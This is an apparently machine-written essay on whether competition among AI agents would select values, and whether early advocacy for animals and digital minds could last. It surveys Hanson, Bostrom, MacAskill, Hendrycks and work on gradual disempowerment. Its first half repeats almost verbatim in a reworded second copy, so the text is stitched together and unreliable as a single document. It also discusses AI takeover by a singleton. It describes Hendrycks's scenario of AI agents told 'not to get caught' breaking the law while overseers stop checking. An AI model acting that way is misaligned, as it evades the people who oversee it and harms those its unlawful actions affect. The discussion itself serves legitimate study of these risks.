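# Competitive selection of values after advanced AI, and whether early moral advocacy would matter

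## Frozen, path-dependent and selected values

Competitive selection of values is the hypothesis that if many agents compete for resources once AI systems do most of the world's work, the moral and other values that help their holders survive and grow will become common, whatever anyone argued for beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both developed versions of it. Two more familiar hypotheses are that AI will give somebody the means to fix values permanently, and that values will keep changing but where they end up will still depend on where they started. Which of the three is right matters in practice to anyone who spends time or money today on spreading concern for animals or for digital minds (programs that may have experiences of their own).

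### Basic terms

An agent's values are the things it tends to bring about for their own sake when it has the power to do so. A parent who wants money to feed a child values the child's welfare, and the money is only a means. The definition covers AI systems as well as people. It is based on what agents do with power, so a company's values may differ from its mission statement.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests an agent or a society counts for their own sake. Dogs are in a society's circle if it bans cruelty to them because they suffer, but not if it does so only because the neighbours complain. Moral advocacy is a deliberate effort to get more people or AI systems to hold certain moral values. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann lists expanding the moral circle to include farm animals, wild animals and digital minds among the values worth spreading.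 Baumann holds that practical work demonstrating what a value is about can also spread that value, so advocacy need not take the form of a campaign.

Hard lock-in means that values become permanently fixed at some date. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

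Soft lock-in, or path dependence, is weaker. Values keep changing, but their starting point has a lasting effect on where they end up. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. Either country's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still affect the far future.

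Under competitive selection, agents whose values help them gain resources or copies become a larger share of all agents. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi compares this to the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies supported more people and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if anyone could have offered them the choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Farming is a practice rather than a value, but Assadi suggests that competition would change what digital minds that are easy to copy and modify want, as well as how they work.

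Fitness is the rate at which a kind of agent, with its values, grows in number or resources relative to others. If one kind grows by 5% a year and another by 4%, the first has the higher fitness. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that families of AI models already replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. The systems whose behaviour leads to more replication become more prevalent, whether or not they or anyone else intends it.

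*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed, for instance by taxing or banning some of them, so that competition no longer determined the outcome.

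### An economy of AI workers

In a hypothetical economy, AI workers do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions. They own or manage resources, start new projects and create more workers. Some of the programs they run may be capable of suffering. Agents who care about that suffering for its own sake hold 10% of all influence, and agents who don't care either way hold the rest. Perhaps the first group has its influence because people campaigned for digital minds in the 2020s and some of the companies that trained the first workers listened.

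Suppose first that values freeze, meaning that at some date every agent fixes its own values and those of all its successors. This assumes that agents can copy values faithfully. If the division of resources also stays fixed, the concerned agents still hold 10% of resources a thousand years later. A campaigner who had raised their share from 10% to 11% before that date would have permanently gained them an extra 1% of all resources.

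If values are path-dependent, the starting share of concerned agents has lasting effects, but no one can predict exactly what they will be. Starting at 10%, the concerned agents might trade their support on some other matter for a rule against running programs that suffer. Later agents would develop under the rule, and some would come to believe in it. The share might then rise to 60% or fall to 5%, and the rule might change beyond recognition. But if the share had started at 1%, too few agents would have asked for the rule, and it would never have existed.

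Now suppose that competition selects among values. Checking whether programs suffer takes computing power, and declining to run the ones that do means turning down some profitable work. Say the concerned agents' resources therefore grow by 4% a year and everyone else's by 5%. If the concerned agents start with 10 of 100 units, after a year they have 10.4 and the others have 94.5, so their share falls from 10% to just over 9.9%. That loss is trivial, but it recurs every year for as long as the growth rates differ. If the campaigners had reached 20%, that share would also fall, but from a higher starting point.

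All of this assumes that concern for digital minds is a net disadvantage, which it may not be. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems give up some immediate replication by helping humans, but they can outgrow systems that keep everything for themselves in the long run if humans preferentially restore the helpful ones after a shared failure. Whether concern for digital minds could earn a comparable reward is a separate question, and it is far from obvious who would provide it.

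### Drift, reflection and takeover

Values can also change or disappear for reasons unrelated to competitive advantage. Random drift is the easiest of these to mistake for selection, because both can produce the same end state.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these kinds of values apart. Selection needs variation, heredity and a difference in how well variants propagate, and the experiment deliberately included all three. Twenty agents attempted arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of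 the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. In the first market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" took over, and accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also reasoned less.

The experimenters then ran a third version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that they could not distinguish from chance over ten runs. The more informative result is that, on average, fewer than seven of the twenty founding agents still had descendants at the end, though none had been any better or worse at surviving. The agents evolved instructions for doing sums, which are quite different from moral values, but the same method applies to both.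 To attribute the loss of a value to selection, one has to compare it with the loss that chance alone would have caused.

Early advocacy has a much more lasting effect when values change by drift than when they change by selection. By a standard result of population genetics, a variant that neither helps nor hurts its holders has a chance of eventually taking over equal to its starting share. Doubling a value's starting share from 10% to 20% would therefore double its chance of prevailing. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in simulated populations without mutation, drift was the main source of change and initial conditions strongly determined the outcome. If a value has a steady competitive disadvantage in a large population, doubling its starting share delays its loss but does little else.

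In moral progress through reflection, agents change their minds because of arguments or evidence, and the balance of values shifts without anyone gaining or losing resources. Some of the 90% in the worker economy might study the question, conclude that certain programs do suffer, and start to care. We can rarely separate reflection from selection in history. Baumann asks whether slavery ended because abolitionists persuaded people or because industrialisation had made slaves obsolete, and suspects that values and technology influence each other. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, distinguishes the two processes when explaining why future societies might all end up alike. People might work out what is morally right and act on it, or cultural evolution might push every society towards one configuration that nobody would call ideal. Competition could also later reverse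 progress made through reflection, because agents persuaded to care about digital minds face the same competitive disadvantage as those who cared from the start.

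## Frozen, path-dependent and selected values

Competitive selection of values is a hypothesis about moral and other values once AI systems do most of the world's work. It holds that if many agents compete for resources, the values that help their holders survive and grow will become common, whatever anyone argued for beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both developed versions of it. Two other views of this period are more familiar. In one, AI lets somebody fix values permanently. In the other, values keep changing, but where they end up still depends on where they started. Which view is right matters in practice to anyone who now spends time or money on spreading concern for animals or for digital minds (programs that may have experiences of their own).

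### Basic terms

An agent's values are the things it tends to bring about for their own sake when it has the power to do so. A parent who wants money to feed a child values the child's welfare, and the money is only a means. The definition covers AI systems as well as people. It is based on what agents do with power, so a company's values may differ from its mission statement.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests an agent or a society counts for their own sake. A society has dogs in its circle if it bans cruelty to them because dogs suffer, and not only because the neighbours complain. Moral advocacy is a deliberate effort to get more people, or AI systems, to hold certain moral values. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* lists expanding the moral circle to include farm animals, wild animals and digital minds among the values worth spreading. On Baumann's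 account, advocacy can take the form of practical work that demonstrates what a value is about, as well as campaigns.

Hard lock-in means that values stop changing after some date. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely.

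Soft lock-in, or path dependence, is weaker. Values keep changing, but their starting point has a lasting effect on where they end up. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. Either country's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still matter to the far future.

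Under competitive selection, agents whose values help them gain resources or copies become a larger share of all agents. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, offers the spread of farming as a historical parallel. Farming produced more food per area than foraging, so farming societies supported more people and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Farming is a practice rather than a value, but Assadi suggests that competition could change what digital minds want as well as how they work, because they are easy to copy and modify.

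Fitness is the rate at which a kind of agent, with its values, grows in number or resources relative to others. If one kind grows by 5% a year and another by 4%, the first has the higher fitness. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that families of AI models already replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behaviour leads to more replication can become more common even if nobody intends it and the systems have no wish to reproduce.

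*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed, for instance by taxing or banning some of them, and so keep competition from determining the outcome.

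### An economy of AI workers

In a hypothetical economy, AI workers do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions. They manage resources, start projects and create more workers. Some of the programs they run may be capable of suffering. Agents who care about that suffering for its own sake hold 10% of all influence in the economy, and agents who are indifferent to it hold the other 90%. The 10% may exist because people campaigned for digital minds in the 2020s and persuaded some of the companies that trained the first workers.

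Suppose first that values freeze. At some date every agent fixes its own values and those of all its successors, which assumes that agents can copy values faithfully. If the division of resources also stays fixed, the concerned agents still hold 10% a thousand years later. A campaigner who had raised their share from 10% to 11% before that date would have permanently gained them an extra 1% of all resources.

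Under path dependence, starting with 10% has a lasting effect, but the effect is harder to predict. The concerned agents might trade their support on some other matter for a rule against running programs that suffer. Later agents start out under the rule, and some come to believe in it. The share may climb to 60% or sink to 5%, and the rule itself may change a good deal. But in a history that began with 1%, too few agents would have asked for the rule for it ever to exist.

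Now suppose that competition selects among values. Agents concerned about suffering programs use computing power to check for them, and turn down some profitable work by declining to run them. Suppose their resources therefore grow by 4% a year, while everyone else's grow by 5%. Out of 100 units of resources, the concerned agents' 10 become 10.4 and the others' 90 become 94.5, so the concerned share falls from 10% to just over 9.9%. That loss is small, but it recurs every year as long as the growth rates differ. If the campaigners had reached 20%, that share would also fall, but from a higher starting point.

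This all assumes that concern is a net disadvantage, which it may not be. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that help humans give up some immediate replication. A lineage that does some helping can still outgrow a wholly self-directed one over the long run, provided that humans preferentially restore the helpful systems after a shared failure. It is unclear whether concern for digital minds could earn a comparable reward, or who would provide it.

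### Drift, reflection and takeover

Values can also spread or disappear for reasons unrelated to competitive advantage. Random drift is the easiest of these to mistake for selection, because both can produce the same end state.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how to tell frozen, path-dependent and selected values apart. Selection needs variation, heredity and a difference in how well variants propagate, and the experimenters deliberately supplied all three. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote. Newcomers replaced the agents that went bankrupt, and each newcomer received a reworded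 copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second it fell to 10%, since agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" took over.

The experimenters then ran a version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but over ten runs they could not distinguish this change from chance. The more telling result is that, on average, fewer than seven of the twenty founding agents still had descendants at the end, though no rule had favoured any of them. The agents evolved instructions for doing sums, which are quite different from moral values, but the same method applies to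 both. To attribute the loss of a value to selection, one has to compare it with the loss that chance would have caused anyway.

Early advocacy has much more effect on the outcome under drift than under steady selection against the advocated value. A standard result of population genetics is that a variant that neither helps nor hurts its holders has a chance of eventually taking over equal to its starting share. Raising the 10% starting share to 20% would therefore double the value's chance of prevailing. If the value has a steady competitive disadvantage in a large population, doubling its starting share mostly just delays its decline. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that, without mutation, drift was the main source of change in its simulations and initial conditions strongly determined the outcome.

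In moral progress through reflection, individual agents change their views because of arguments or evidence, so the balance of values can shift without anyone gaining or losing resources. Some of the 90% in the worker economy might study whether programs suffer, conclude that certain programs do, and start to care. Historical cases rarely show this process in isolation. Baumann asks whether slavery ended because abolitionists persuaded people or because industrialisation had made slaves obsolete, and suspects that causation between values and technology runs both ways. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, also distinguishes reflection from selection when it discusses why future societies might all end up alike. People might work out what is morally right and act on it, or cultural evolution might push every society towards one configuration that is far from ideal.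 Values reached through reflection are still subject to selection afterwards. Agents who come to care about digital minds bear the same costs as those who cared from the start, so competition could later reverse the shift in values.

Takeover by one misaligned AI, meaning a system whose aims differ from those its makers intended, is the danger most people have heard of. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which a single self-improving AI comes to dominate, from "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. A takeover belongs to the first kind of future. The winner would be a singleton, able to end competition and freeze its own values, and the 10% would immediately fall to zero unless the winner happened to care about digital suffering. Selection, by contrast, requires many agents to keep competing. It could operate even if every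 AI worker began with exactly the aims its makers intended, so success in technical alignment would not by itself remove it.

### Why early values might persist

How much advocacy can achieve depends heavily on which of these processes is at work. MacAskill (2025) gives an example in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay on path dependence. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future it then gets is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add the missing 90% with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. But people can achieve the larger gain only if their influence lasts, and it won't if competition leads to the same values regardless.

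MacAskill's Forethought essay argues against the general form of this worry, that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods. An effect avoids this only if it could easily have failed to happen, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He prefers the term to "lock-in", which suggests that nobody could leave the state in question, when often the people in power could change their views but won't.

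He first explains why values have changed so much until now. Rulers and reformers die, they cannot determine what the next generation will want, and the institutions they leave behind stop representing their goals. Advanced AI could remove all these limits. A government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted from its interpretation, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. People who live indefinitely, whether as software or through medicine, could hold on to power and keep their values in force. Most new beings would probably be AIs whose preferences somebody designs, and people might also edit their own preferences to make a conviction unshakeable.

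Sources of disruption might also disappear. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, new technology stops upsetting the existing order. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them. A ruler might also gain permanent control in stages. Ten secure years may be enough to arrange twenty more, and those twenty enough to arrange forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events that would cause the fall will occur.

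The case for persistence relies partly on competition ending or weakening, which believers in selection doubt will happen. MacAskill lists rivalry between people, companies, countries and ideologies among the reasons societies change, and thinks it might cease if power became concentrated worldwide. Strong defence could have a similar effect by making conquest unprofitable. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds to the doubt by arguing that evolutionary forces are unlikely to make a single sort of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them. The paper also lists the first legal and moral framework for digital beings among the early choices that could have effects that last indefinitely.

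The reply is reasonable, but it depends much more on coordination than on understanding. Foragers who saw where farming would lead still had to compete with neighbouring farmers. The claim that many kinds of society remain possible is also weaker than an advocate needs, because competition might permit many stable arrangements and still rule out every one in which agents spend resources to prevent digital suffering. If competition among AI agents continues to select values, will today's advocacy for animals and digital minds have any lasting effect?

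## Why competition might select values in an AI economy

The argument that competition would select values, and so could undo an advocate's work, is older than today's AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggested that if people learned to copy their minds into computers, replication would become so fast and cheap that Darwinian evolution might again have a powerful influence on human values. The general argument has five premises, and different authors have been the main defenders of different ones.

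1. Many agents persist, and none of them takes over. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this because companies, armies and private users want different systems, and because many AIs are more likely to improve step by step than one is to leap ahead of all the others.
2. Their values vary. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that variety would survive even error-free copying, since minds go on learning, add new abilities and combine in ways that nobody fully predicts. Some people alive today would also happily make as many copies of themselves as they could.
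3. Values affect growth. An agent that spends resources on something other than growing ends up with less than one that doesn't. Hanson and Bostrom both build their scenarios on this.
4. Agents pass on their values well enough for selection to act. Hendrycks holds that each generation only has to resemble the last, whether through copied code, reused training data or imitation.
5. Nothing stops the process. According to Hanson (2008), the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep control of evolution in the long run.

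Variation, inheritance and differences in growth are the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Hendrycks points out that they don't depend on genes, and cites the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average from one period to the next:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an agent with the value in question and 0 for an agent without it, w is the factor by which the agent's resources grow, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is any change of value between an agent and its successor. All averages are weighted by resources. In the economy of AI workers, concerned agents hold 10% of resources, and their resources grow by 4% a year, against 5% for everyone else. The covariance term is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.01) / 1.049, so it lowers the concerned agents' share by about 0.09 percentage points a year. The other term is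 zero if all agents pass on their values unchanged. But if one in a thousand indifferent agents came to care each year, that term would add about 0.09 points, and the share would hold steady.

Selection can work even when values are inherited imperfectly, but a steady flow of converts in one direction could cancel its effect. Bostrom likewise argues that if agents who enjoy life for its own sake sometimes have successors who care only about growth, there has to be an equal flow the other way to offset the loss.

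### Wages and the cost of a copy

People in rich countries have more than they need to survive, so they can act on their values even when doing so leaves them worse off. The Malthusian step in the argument removes this surplus. In a Malthusian condition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, a population grows until each member has only what it needs to survive.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage of a copied worker: the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. In an invented example, hardware and power for one copy cost $4,000 a year. Training a good accountant costs $1 million, which the owner wants back within a year, and there are 10,000 copies, so training adds $100 per copy. If the extra is another $100, the formula gives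 a wage of $4,200. If human accountants earned $60,000 before, the first copies earn that too, and each brings in almost $56,000 more than it costs. Anyone who can get hardware therefore makes more copies, until the wage falls to $4,200.

A copy that cared about programs that suffer could give away nine-tenths of its pay and still cover its costs if it earned $60,000. If it earned $4,200, it would have $100 left after costs, or 2.4% of its pay, so it couldn't give away 10% and still pay for its own hardware.

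All this requires copies to multiply faster than the economy. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson's estimate that median world income was then roughly five times subsistence. If digital workers started with the same margin and their numbers doubled every month, the margin would be gone in about two and a half months, even if the economy doubled every year, which is far faster than any economy on record. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, since copies don't need time to grow up. A government that promised every upload a minimum income while letting them copy freely would soon go bankrupt.

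Economic growth can't outpace population growth forever. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson calculates that if income merely doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Once economic growth slows, even a slowly growing population catches up with it.

The timing of a fall in human wages is much less certain than the fall itself. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make human workers more productive and raise their wages, and only later replace them and push wages down. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, likewise thinks that technical progress could keep human wages stable or even raise them for a while, but finds it highly plausible that they will fall below subsistence in the long run, when progress slows and land and energy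 become the main constraints.

A bigger difficulty for the argument about values is that people also earn income from owning hardware, land and power stations. Econlib reports Hanson agreeing that the few remaining humans could live well above subsistence while a vastly larger number of machines earned just enough to keep running. Owners like these could spend a great deal on concern for digital minds if they wanted to, so low wages don't show that nobody has anything left to spend. That conclusion also requires that owners who spend on other things fall behind owners who reinvest everything. They probably do, other things equal, but this is the comparison between 4% and 5% again, and it works much more slowly than a worker's inability to pay for hardware.

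### Hanson's frontier and its settlers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies the argument to the outer edge of space colonisation, where it is easiest to state exactly. In his model, a ship, or "seed", lands at a star or other site with resources and starts a colony. The colony grows for a time and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the first seed to reach an empty site keeps it. He also assumes the process has run long enough for selection to determine what happens at the outer edge.

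Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then leaves N/A successors. If it launches 1,000 and one in a hundred survives, it leaves ten. But a rival could stop growing earlier, launch only 100 seeds, and still leave one successor, which would arrive before the other ten. Colonies that give up spare successors for speed pull ahead, so at the front N/A falls to 1 and all growth goes into speed. A colony that kept resources for art or for its members' welfare would launch later or send fewer seeds, and fall behind.

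This result is strong, but it applies only at the colonisation front. Most colonised space lies behind the front, and slower settlers might keep whatever they reached first. The result also depends on nobody enforcing property rights in unclaimed sites. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which seems right unless everyone agrees on the rules before setting out.

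People today hold many values that do nothing for their survival, which needs explaining if selection is this powerful. *This is the Dream Time* argues that wealth cushions mistakes and that the world changes faster than behaviour can adapt. The most obvious sign is that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Hanson also lists charity and morals among the things people spend more on in good times, and concern for farm animals would presumably count. He expects this "dreamtime" to be brief, because groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons already grow much faster than their neighbours. (Bostrom puts the Hutterite average at nine children per woman, but that figure comes from a study published in 1953, and a group with high fertility needn't keep it.) Hanson adds that a few choices about coordination made during the dreamtime could permanently change the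 options of everyone who comes later.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a nearer stage, in which "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, do the work. Selection can act without waiting for new variants, because employers copy the people who already do best. Hanson guesses that most ems would descend from about a thousand humans, all very able and devoted to their work. They would spend half or more of their waking hours working for pay that barely kept them running, though they would also have friends, some leisure and beautiful virtual surroundings. Nobody in this scenario selects for or against concern for animals, so its spread or disappearance would depend largely on whether those thousand people happened to have it. What people believed beforehand could therefore matter a good deal.

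In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson argues that with enough selection, our descendants will probably value having more descendants, directly and knowingly. Evolution has always favoured creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of particular desires, which misfire when circumstances change. An agent that knew it wanted descendants and reasoned from that goal would cope better with varied environments. Hanson thinks the same outcome would follow even if a government controlled reproduction, because selection would then favour whoever was best at gaining influence over the government. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, which he thinks would risk a slow decay of civilisation. In a postscript, he allows that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also happens to serve other values, but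 he doubts that anyone could maintain such a state for long.

The argument is weakest in its step from behaviour to motive, because selection acts on what agents do. An agent that wants descendants for their own sake and an agent that gathers resources now to protect digital minds later may act alike for a very long time. The debate over "strategy-stealing" is about whether altruists could keep pace in this way. If they could, selection would favour patience and thrift without favouring any particular final aim.

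### Losing leisure and consciousness

Bostrom starts from similar economics but is more concerned with whether anything worthwhile would survive than with which goals would win. In his All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, games, love and art, stop being useful. Our taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will keep helping. The fittest worker of the future might do nothing but intense, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

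In the other scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, consciousness disappears. Uploads discover that they can rent an arithmetic module, then a language module, and then an executive module that manages their affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standards spread. Uploads who outsource their thinking outcompete those who prefer to do their own. Eventually the economy might consist of immensely intricate structures, with nobody conscious to benefit from the wealth. Bostrom concedes that modules may have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient cluster is about the size of a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

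This would be an odd defeat for advocates of digital minds. If no program is conscious, no program suffers, so the harm they campaigned against would disappear along with everything good.

Play and art might survive because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom considers this but isn't reassured, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get the same information using fewer resources. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

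Bostrom also points out that the losers of this competition needn't die out. Agents who enjoy life might remain as numerous as before while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He considers that a disaster too, because of the good they could have done with the resources that others took. But whether they survive matters for advocacy, because a community that protects digital minds on its own servers has achieved something lasting even if it ends up with a millionth of the economy, although it can't help the programs that everyone else runs.

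Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume either that future conditions would reward such behaviour or that they would not. He aims to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing better things by default, not to make a forecast.

### Farming and practices that last

The historical evidence that competition can have this effect comes mostly from Assadi's example of farming. Farming closely fits his definition of an evolutionary future because the change was large and lasting. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and deliberately created competition, such as elections. It covers both good and bad results.

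The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history because early farmers were less healthy than foragers. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it and no Stone Age institution could have coordinated a refusal. He thinks competition for land plausibly drove the change, but that does not settle how much of farming's spread came from conquest.

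Competition can change what people do without replacing them. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that a group with an advantage eventually forces others either to adopt its practices or to lose their resources to it. A forager who takes up farming to keep the family's land may keep the same values. Values change much more reliably when one group replaces another, or when children grow up knowing only the new way of life.

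Many lasting practices also look uncompetitive. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would save them the cost of illness from pollution. Some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. The religious examples are less clear than the nuclear one, since a religion that encourages large families may have survived because it does so.

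Assadi gives two reasons why such practices may not last. One is the Malthusian argument again, that today's wealth lets people indulge preferences that poorer descendants could not afford. The other is that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to eliminate less competitive practices. For example, generals who are ready for the last war can be wrong about the next only because the two wars are so different. If technology stopped changing, the arrangements best suited to it would have time to displace all the others.

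An AI economy complicates this second reason because both technological change and selection would speed up. Technology might change much faster than it does now, but Hendrycks argues that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and a generation of AI systems could take minutes. Nobody knows which would be faster. It is therefore safest to infer little about the next three thousand years from uncompetitive practices that have lasted three centuries.

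In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) uses "value erosion" for what is lost when competition gives people reason to sacrifice something they value. Privacy and relative equality are plausible cases today. "Value erosion" implies that the outcome is bad, while "evolutionary future" does not, and Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad enough to count as erosion. Competition doesn't always erode values; car makers, for example, compete partly on safety because buyers will pay for it. A value survives competition quite easily if customers share it, but animals and digital minds can rarely protect their own interests this way because they are rarely customers.

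### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI systems that people build and sell, and expects selection to begin while humans are still nominally in charge. In one illustration, most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught. Those agents have more options than the law-abiding ones, so they tend to do better, and competitors copy them. Overseers check the agents carefully at first, but stop after months without needing to correct anything, because checking costs money. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and the original makers' intentions have less and less influence.

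This kind of copying already happens with ordinary software. Microsoft could make its own browser hard to avoid, but users left it anyway, and the company moved to a new one that shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. The successful design spread because a competitor adopted it, without any process like biological reproduction.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. The word is slightly misleading, because he counts behaviour as selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Under that definition, it is nearly a truism that selection favours selfishness. The claim that needs evidence is that an AI system would be copied less if it treated humans well. At present the opposite is often true, as people deploy systems they find useful, and the market experiment by Pilgrim and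 colleagues produced more accurate agents when wrong answers cost money. Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps a system spread, but adds that merely appearing useful can help it just as much. His case is therefore strongest for conduct that customers can't see or don't care about, which will often include the treatment of animals and of other programs.

### Losing power and losing values

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also describes competition pushing the world toward outcomes few people would choose, but its main claim is about who has power. It argues that economies and states mostly serve people because they have always needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work instead, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes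 on AI profits has as little need to please its citizens as one funded by oil. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence law and public opinion, which speeds up the change. All of this could happen without any AI seizing power, and even if every system did what its designers intended.

Humans could lose power to AI systems without any change in which values prevail. The AI systems that filled every job and office might share human concerns, including concern for animals, and pass them on. Humans could also keep control of every company and government while competition filled the top posts with people who cared only about growth. An argument that humans will lose power therefore does not by itself show that concerns such as animal welfare will be lost, or vice versa.

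Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultural competition could favour different values once AI systems also create, spread and choose between ideas. Ideas and moral beliefs have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. With AI systems taking part, the ideas they can easily understand and transmit would gain an advantage, and an ideology hostile to humans could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B. This is decent evidence that a pattern can persist through AI training without anyone intending it, but weak evidence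 about values, because a manner of speaking doesn't put a model at a disadvantage or have to compete with anything.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The selection argument needs progress only until copied workers are cheap and capable enough to replace people. Assadi's reasoning suggests that if technology stalled after that, competition would have longer to act on whatever remained.

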